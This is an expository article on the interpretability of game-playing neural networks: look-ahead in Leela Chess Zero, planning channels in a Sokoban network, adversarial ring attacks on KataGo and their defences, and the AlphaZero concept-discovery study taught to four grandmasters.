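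Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But this result depends on the sacrifices. In puzzles where the first move and the reply land on different squares, setting the other weights to zero did more damage than setting this one to zero.

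Other heads seem to compute the effects of the follow-up. Their weights resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. The team found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, a rook on h4 would attack the king along the h-file, so the rook heads should carry this information away from h4. When the team stopped the heads for the piece on the follow-up square from passing on information from that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

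The last test used a probe. Given the landing square of the first move, $t$, the probe estimates the probability that the follow-up lands on square $y$:

$$P(y \mid t) \propto \exp\left((U h_y)^{\top} V h_t\right)$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_t$ are the network's activations on the two squares, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices that the probe learns. Applied after layer 12, the probe found the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves and in which the reply is predictable. In an ordinary position, the follow-up often depends on the opponent's reply.

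### Look-ahead or a very detailed pattern?

A chess player commenting on Jenner's post objected that these tests can't separate look-ahead from recognising patterns that span several moves. The network might have learned that a knight move to g6 often works when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, and then learned exceptions one at a time, such as a bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. A network like this would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would harm it too. Unfamiliar positions would reveal the difference, because only a program that plays the moves through would find a defence it had never met before.

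Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network could learn about a blocked checkmate on one square, on a whole file, for any rook, or for any piece that attacks along a line, and as what it learns covers more cases, it becomes a general method. He places Leela Chess Zero somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads do similar work in many different positions.

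Whichever description is better, the patching results show that information about a later move helps determine the current one. They don't show a general procedure for playing moves through, and they cover only one line of play per puzzle. Jenner therefore calls this look-ahead and keeps the word "search" for comparing several lines. He strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares lines too, but the study doesn't test this.

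### When the network drops the right move

Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move that the look-ahead supports. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the same chess network with the logit lens, which skips the later layers and reads move probabilities from an earlier one. In many puzzles, the winning move has the highest probability in some middle layer but not in the final output. The study calls these forgotten puzzles. With selection rules close to Jenner's, it found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

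In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table tracks that move through the network, alongside the queen retreat the network finally chooses. The last column tracks the winning knight move in Jenner's example, which the network solves.

| Read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) | Jenner's example: knight to g6 (wins) |
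|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Layer 4 | 47.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Layer 8 | 51.8% | 0.02% | 10.8% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 35.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 33.2% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 70.7% |

In layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and three of them lose badly, so the 45.7% in that layer reflects a preference for captures rather than look-ahead. The winning capture becomes clearly more probable than the others only in layer 12, which contains the head that carries information back from the follow-up. The last two layers then reduce its probability to 5.8%. The probability of the winning knight move in Jenner's example also dips in layer 13, but it recovers.

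The network's value output contradicts its choice of move in the forgotten puzzle. It gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen captures on f1 and a 0.3% chance after the retreat, which the network chose. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output likewise rates the position after the correct move higher than the one after the network's move.

The study repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed there. The follow-up square was again unusually important, and the probe found it with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on the solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, setting the single attention weight to zero cut the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still supports the right move, but something else outweighs it.

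The likely cause is a preference for safe play. In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. To measure such preferences, the study calculated how much a layer's favoured moves would change a concept such as king safety:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ assigns to move $m$, and $c(s_m) - c(s)$ is the change in the concept's score if the player makes that move. Early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

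The study then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than changes in random directions did. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. The same change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the network favor bold moves on puzzles that reward them, rather than from restoring solutions it had already found.

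When the study ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. The forgetting therefore doesn't come from a wrong training target. A preference for safety probably helps in most games and carries over to rare positions where it doesn't. Removing the last layer would weaken the network overall, since the complete network is about 600 Elo points stronger than one that stops at layer 13. The search still finds the forgotten moves with enough simulations, but the low prior slows it down. Someone reading the search record could therefore see a low prior and miss that the network had favoured the move a few layers earlier.

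### Human concepts and planning features in the layers

In another chess network, late layers also seem harder to describe in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six ideas that chess players use, such as control of the centre and a knight on a secure advanced square. Their best probes recognised these ideas with about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically with only 50–65% by layer 15.

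Lomasov and colleagues describe the late layers as alien, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. As with AlphaZero's late blocks, the network may have stored the concepts differently or stopped needing them. The six concepts also describe the current position, so late layers that deal mainly with candidate moves would score badly on them.

The team also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. They report drops of 10–20%, but their best method lost only 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They think the drop shows that the network relies on memorised positions. The drop could also mean that the probes, which were trained on standard chess, didn't transfer well.

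Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to find planning concepts in Leela Chess Zero without specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from features, only a few of which can be active at once. Poupart trained the autoencoder on pairs of positions a few moves ahead, one from the best line and one from a worse line. He separated the features both positions share from those that differ, hoping the differences would show why one plan is better.

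A few of the features look meaningful, including one related to the safety of pieces and another to threats by rooks, but Poupart picked these examples by hand. A classifier that used the differing features to tell the best lines from the worse ones scored only 0.57, where 1 is perfect, and using the shared features worked almost as well, at 0.54. The method therefore hasn't yet isolated what makes a plan good.

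### A more complete mechanism in Sokoban

Researchers have made much more progress with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies has three convolutional layers, which it runs three times before every step, and it keeps its activations from one step to the next. It has no search, and its designers gave it no model of how moves change the board.

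In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call this planning only if the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than ones that received only the board. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes changed when an obvious path turned out to be blocked. By altering the activations that held a plan, the team could steer the player towards a different one.

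In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that these plans predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The player also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then explained how the weights build a plan. Many of the network's channels stand for a direction. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares and a "right" channel on the next two. A person can read the plan from these channels without a probe.

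The plan starts as short stretches of activity next to the boxes and targets. Filters then extend each stretch square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker filters create turns by passing activity from one direction to another. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route. These values erase the route, letting another take over. When two routes compete for a box, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect first, although no channel appears to measure length.

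Several experiments support this account. When the team erased the information that the 59 plan-holding channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 random plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when the team made the filters that extend plans 1.4 times as strong.

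The account has gaps, since the team couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. But it explains how the network builds a plan and chooses between alternatives, which nobody has done for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four networks from separate training runs.

### What remains untested in Go

Nobody seems to have run comparable tests on a Go network. The closest evidence is Du's conclusion that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics, which suggests that it doesn't look ahead. But ladders have a shortcut, because a stone on the relevant diagonal settles the result. Life-and-death problems often have no such shortcut, so they would be a better test. A researcher could take problems that begin with a sacrifice and patch the activations at the point where the follow-up will be played. Jenner's method should work here because Leela Zero mostly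 keeps information about a point at the corresponding position in its grids.

The Sokoban mechanism is less likely to carry over. A Sokoban plan is a route that the network can mark on the board, and no opponent interferes with it. A sequence in Go depends on the opponent's replies, and captures can empty points that the players then fill again. The Sokoban network also applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can keep extending a plan. AlphaGo's policy network passes each position through its layers once, and every layer has its own weights. A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that this could limit look-ahead in chess transformers too, noting that one such network gained little from more than about eight layers.

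The filter sizes in the 2016 AlphaGo set another limit. The first layer reaches two points in each direction and the next eleven reach one point each, so information can travel at most 13 points along a line on a board 19 points wide. The policy network could still look ahead in a local fight. Doing so could have helped it in training, because it learned to predict the moves of people who were often looking ahead themselves.

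## Where does a Go program's understanding part from ours?

Human Go players learn in their first months to tell when one of their groups is about to die. In 2022, researchers found that KataGo, a program stronger than every professional, could not do this reliably for groups of one particular shape.

### The circular group

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by feeding positions to KataGo's network and reading the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights.

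When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early, under computer rules that give no points for territory with dead enemy stones still in it. A hard-coded restriction on passing stopped this completely. The team then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, which exposed a mistake KataGo made about the game itself.

In a typical game, the adversary plays poorly from the start and leaves a small group any player would call dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly encloses the ring and then captures it. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's value network usually estimates its winning chance at above 99% for most of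 the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps little because it relies on the value network, which makes the same mistake in position after position until the capture is very close. The adversary also learned to set its traps earlier against deeper searches. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

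The adversary is a weak player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the KGS server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it was still predicting their replies as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues also cite another group's attack on a copy of AlphaZero. That attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits, but nobody can run any of these tests on the 2016 AlphaGo.

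People can use the ring strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on KGS, a version of KataGo, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. In ordinary play, strong Go programs have the advantage over people. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding territory. Many observers had thought even one win would be a success. David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

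### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others.

The second defence consisted of nine rounds in which a copy of KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved copy. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution was causing the vulnerability.

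| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" (no ring) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
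| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but all three defended programs still lost to ring attacks. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program had 4,096 visits. The ring attack on the December 2023 version won just 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

In the arms race, each improved program learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and then lost to a ring that was slightly different in size or had different stones inside. People barely notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. What the programs learned was therefore narrower than the human idea of a surrounded ring.

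The gift attack exploits a different gap. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum summary of the study, Wu reports that the network's predictions for these positions don't change when he changes the version of the rule. The shape is fairly common and usually harmless, so he suspects the network overgeneralises from the harmless cases.

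No one seems to have published a comparable attack on a 2025 or 2026 KataGo network, so it's unclear how vulnerable the current ones are. KataGo's training site lists a strong new network from April 2026, but the site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which would rarely reveal a weakness they share. KataGo has since released a transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was weaker than KataGo's convolutional networks at the same search budget, so testing the new one would be informative.

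### Counting round a loop

In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, Wu proposed a hypothesis to explain the ring mistake. He said he was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right, but he had no direct evidence from inside the network.

A convolutional network's filters are small, so information about a liberty or an eye at one end of a chain reaches the other end by passing from stone to stone, layer by layer. An easy way to count liberties is to keep running totals. If a total of 3 arrives at a stone from the east and the stone touches one more liberty, a total of 4 continues west. Other totals travel east, and the network adds up what arrives at each stone from both sides.

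For a chain of stones numbered in order, the count at stone $i$ after $k$ steps in each direction is

$$C_k(i) = \ell_i + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\ell_{i-j} + \ell_{i+j}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties that stone $i$ contributes. If the chain has two ends, the sums run out of stones and the count stops at the correct total. A ring has no ends, so the sums keep going around and count the same liberties again. In a ring of 20 stones with 4 liberties in all, the totals have covered the ring once after 10 steps each way, and the count is about 4. After 20 steps it is at least 8, and after 40 steps at least 16. Leela Zero's 40 blocks contain 80 layers, which is enough for several laps, so the count would make a ring in serious danger look very safe.

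To count correctly, the network would need to keep track of which stones it had already included. Wu compares failing to do this to a common programming mistake, where code that doesn't mark the places it has visited works on branching structures but fails on loops. Keeping track uses some of the network's capacity and brings little benefit in training. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, shouldn't cause trouble, because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

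The network may be overcounting something other than literal liberties, especially in KataGo, which receives liberty counts as input. Wu expects a strong network to track what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves a capture would realistically take. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move, the capture takes three moves, so the group has three fighting liberties.

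Another possibility is that the program counts a single eye twice, which would explain the blunders. Two eyes keep a group alive, so a dead ring with one eye would look permanently safe. Wu has seen what looks like the same misjudgement with eyes, and he recommends that researchers study eyes first because the effect should be easier to recognise.

Some evidence fits the hypothesis. When Wu edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed loop, the misjudgement disappeared, even though the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits of one or two stones and compared KataGo's activations. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring broke, but not when the team altered a ring that was already broken. Training on ring positions changed the same channels.

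This evidence is only correlational, because the team didn't test these channels by patching. The defended and undefended networks begin to differ clearly around layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may reflect a mistake the network has already made.

The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. A transformer doesn't need to pass totals between neighbours, yet it also misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions. But Wu's explanation also relies on the shortage of examples, which the transformer result doesn't rule out. A transformer might learn a different shortcut that fails on the same rare shape.

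A patching experiment like Du's on ladders could test the hypothesis properly. A researcher would look for channels whose values add up along a chain, level off when the chain has two ends, and keep growing from layer to layer when it forms a ring. The researcher would then block the running total at one stone of the ring while leaving the board unchanged. If KataGo then evaluated the position as it would a broken ring, this would be strong evidence that the double counting causes the mistake. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Du didn't study the attack but thought a rough explanation was probably not hard to find.

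If Wu is right, the 2016 AlphaGo may have had a milder version of the problem. Its networks could pass information at most 13 points, so by the formula above they could have double-counted only on rings of up to 26 stones. On larger rings, they couldn't have taken in the whole shape.

### KataGo against perfect play

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, measured mistakes in endgame puzzles rather than in the strange positions that the ring attack deliberately creates. They used a program that solves these puzzles exactly. In each puzzle, most of the board is settled and several small, independent areas remain. The solver works out each area separately and then finds the best order of play. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so any mistake loses the game.

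The table gives the error rates of a strong KataGo network, where an error is any move that throws away the best result.

| Puzzle set | Positions | Errors without search | Errors with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles from a book on Go mathematics | 22 | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| The same puzzles with the areas clearly separated | 22 | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| Positions from perfect games that start from nine puzzles | 126 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
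| Simpler positions derived from one puzzle | 371 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Many positions in the two larger sets have between 4 and 10 winning moves, while the original puzzles have only one or two. KataGo also played full games against the solver, starting from winning positions in the third set and using 500 visits per move. It failed to win 9.2% of them.

More search didn't always help KataGo. In one puzzle, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Its estimated chances of winning were high for both good and bad moves, so the search had little basis for choosing between them.

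KataGo also often finds a winning move without finding the most valuable one. In 345 positions from the easiest set, the solver could identify which moves gained the most locally. With 100 visits, KataGo always chose a winning move in these positions, but it chose one of the most valuable moves only 73.8% of the time. Its ranking of the remaining areas by size is therefore only approximate, though a researcher who saw only its wins might conclude that it ranks them as a careful human player tries to. Husna and Müller found that KataGo has particular trouble with long corridors of similar value and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less.

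### A label that fits almost everywhere

Suppose a researcher finds a channel that seems to count liberties and tests this on one position from each of 10,000 ordinary games. If rings in danger occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, at most about ten of the positions are likely to distinguish a true count from Wu's running total. A channel that gets every ring wrong could still score 99.9%. The label "counts liberties" would explain most of the network's moves well enough, but it would give the wrong prediction in the ring positions where KataGo loses.

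High probe scores have the same weakness, and they also don't show whether the network uses the concept. A better test uses positions where two plausible definitions disagree, such as the board from which Du removed the ladder, but a researcher has to think of the rival definition first. Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited rings before their adversary did. Training an adversary is therefore another way to find where a label stops being accurate.

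Commenters on the forum post disagreed about what the ring mistake implies for the idea that different learners converge on the same natural concepts. One argued that liberties are as clear a concept as any in Go, yet KataGo still learned something slightly different. Wu replied that two simple concepts are involved, the set of empty points next to a group, which is more elegant to define, and the running total, which is easier to compute. The two concepts match in nearly every game, so training on ordinary games does little to favor the first.

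An obvious reply is that human concepts also fail in unusual positions. Wu points out that capturing races vary so much that many remain difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Rings of stones are also an exception to the rule that two false eyes normally don't save a group. An eye is false when the stones around it aren't properly connected, so the opponent can capture some of them and destroy the eye. But if the stones form a ring through both eyes, each part of the ring touches both, and the group lives. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. Someone who judges each eye only by the stones next to it will wrongly call the group dead.

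So a concept can have exceptions, and it would be unfair to say that KataGo lacks the concepts of liberties and eyes because it misjudges rings. People and programs differ in how easily they correct the mistake. A player who knows about the two-headed dragon can recognise it at any size, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against the ring attack. KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year by May 2024, but a new adversary still beat it with a larger ring.

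## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

KataGo's trouble with rings is a case where people have knowledge that a program lacks. Go programs probably also contain knowledge that people lack, since they beat even the best human players, and part of the reason may be ideas that no player has had yet. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wants to find such ideas inside a network and teach them to people.

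### What people know and what machines know

In the recorded talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) draws two overlapping circles, H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. The overlap is shared knowledge, H − M is knowledge only humans have, and M − H is knowledge only the machine has.

Kim's example of such a gap between people is the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and takes time to grow. English has no word for it, and a listener would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to really understand it. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because they don't share even basics like having a family or wanting to survive.

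Kim thinks interpretability researchers, including herself, spent years trying to explain everything in networks using concepts people already had. One popular family of methods highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image network's decision. In 2018, Kim and her colleagues found that the highlighted images looked almost the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Kim says people assumed that something about pixels would explain the network because they could see pixels. Probes are much better tested, but they also find only concepts that people have already labelled.

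Kim places AlphaGo's move 37 in M − H, the set of concepts that only the machine has. Players can explain the move at length in hindsight, but in her view they still don't know how to generalise it. Generalisation is a useful test of whether someone has learned a concept, because learning it should help them play better in positions they have never seen.

### Comparing chosen and rejected lines

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that people don't have. Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player, led the team, which included Kim. The final version came out in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

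To find concepts that explain plans, the team used AlphaZero's search as well as its network. AlphaZero played 1,308 games from a wide range of openings. From these, the team picked 3,974 positions where two late versions of the program chose different moves and the difference mattered by the stronger version's evaluation. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. Both already played better than any human, so the difference between them was unlikely to be beginner's knowledge.

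In each position, the search produced a line that AlphaZero preferred and others that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The team looked for a list of multipliers $v$, one per activation, that solves this problem:

$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for every } t$$

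Here $v \cdot z$ is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe, with the entries of $v$ as the multipliers. The inequalities require this sum to be at least as high on the preferred line as on the rejected line at every step. Minimising the total size of the multipliers pushes most of them to zero, which keeps $v$ simple. The resulting $v$ is the candidate concept, a direction in the activations that the plan increases. For plans that work by preventing something, the team reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, and left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

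Setting every multiplier to zero solves the formula as literally written, because both sides of every inequality are then zero and the total size is as small as possible. That solution is useless, so a working version needs the left side to exceed the right by some margin, say 1.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with these values:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
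| After one move | 3, 5 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| After two moves | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, −2 |

The second activation differs more between the two lines after one move, but after two moves it is higher on the rejected line. The first is higher by 1 on the preferred line both times. With a margin of 1, the solution is therefore $v = (1, 0)$, which gives the second activation no weight.

One of the two layers the team searched has 16,384 activations. A single position gives far fewer inequalities than that, so it's easy to find a $v$ that satisfies them all but may not describe anything beyond that position.

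The team checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In positions that hadn't been used to find $v$, the inequalities held 92% of the time for themes from a set of strategic chess puzzles and about 76% of the time for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing the activations towards the $v$ for a theme also made AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme. Unlike the earlier probing study of AlphaZero, this gives causal evidence that the network uses these directions. But the test didn't cover the new concepts.

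### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each candidate $v$, the team collected example positions in which the inequalities also held. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the test examples. The team trained it on some of the examples to copy the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

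This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the published examples of concepts that passed, the student quickly reached a level on the test positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. Students taught with a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. So the examples seem to be good general chess lessons as well as lessons in one concept. This matters for the human experiment, which had no comparison group.

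The second filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, then counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The raw boards covered almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans.

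To score a single concept, they tried to rebuild $v$ from the main directions of each set of games:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{b}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i h_i \Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_{c}\Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i a_i \Bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_k$ are directions from the human games, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and $b$ and $c$ are the best amounts of each. The two terms are the errors that remain. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ the team tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

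The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. Each $v$ came from AlphaZero's own games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage. The score also compares games rather than people's knowledge, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play could pass as new. Some of AlphaZero's habits may not be insights, either. Schut and colleagues point out that its training doesn't reward quick wins, so it sometimes wins slowly where a person would simplify the position to finish sooner.

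### The test with four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, different from the other players'. The test had three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each. In phase 1 the players tried to solve puzzles unaided. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3 they tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats.

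Nobody told the players what the concepts were, or even which puzzles belonged together. The method produces a list of numbers and some example positions, so there was no verbal explanation to give. Kim says the team also avoided explanation methods because of their known failures, and relied on the players to work out the connections themselves.

| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
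|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives player 4's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16. Together, the players went from 25% to 47%, a large gain for people at this level. Kim says their coaches can spend weeks or months, sometimes years, teaching them one new thing.

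The experiment was very small. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for this mix of gains and losses. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker than the published error implies. Player 1, who accounts for nearly half of the total gain, started from zero, so their score could not have fallen.

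A bigger problem is that the players may have learned only to look for the kind of move an engine would play. Schut (2025), in the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, acknowledges that the experiment didn't test them on a concept they hadn't been taught. Schut doubts that this effect was large, because all four already worked extensively with chess engines, and adds that it would be useful to learn anyway. That's true, but it wouldn't show that they had learned the concept. The players never saw $v$, only strong lines of play in difficult positions. They might have improved just as much with random positions from AlphaZero's games, a control that was used for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

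Some of the scores may also understate what the players learned. In phase 3 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies.

### A pawn on h6

One concept involves placing pieces well while restricting the opponent's, along with some tactics. The player who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

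In one of the phase 1 puzzles, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, encouraging Black to chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. White ends up with the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

That pawn matters in one line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. Players normally sacrifice a queen for something immediate, like checkmate, but here White just continues developing. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but White would be lost if the pawn weren't there.

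AlphaZero's predicted main line doesn't include the queen sacrifice, and both queens stay on the board for a long time. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6", and gave reasons that didn't involve the sacrifice. The pawn on h6 makes the f-pawn advance that Black would like to play less attractive, and it gives White a target when attacking on that side.

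All of this is ordinary chess vocabulary, and provoking a weakness with a bishop is an old idea. The study agrees, and says that only the combination is new. But it's hard to see what the combination is. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster could explain that plan too, but called the pawn push "not natural". The study acknowledges that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common.

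To get some idea of what a new concept means, the team linked it statistically to concepts that people had labelled. This one was linked most strongly to space and to recapturing pieces. But the full network contains 29% of all possible links, so a link doesn't narrow down the meaning much.

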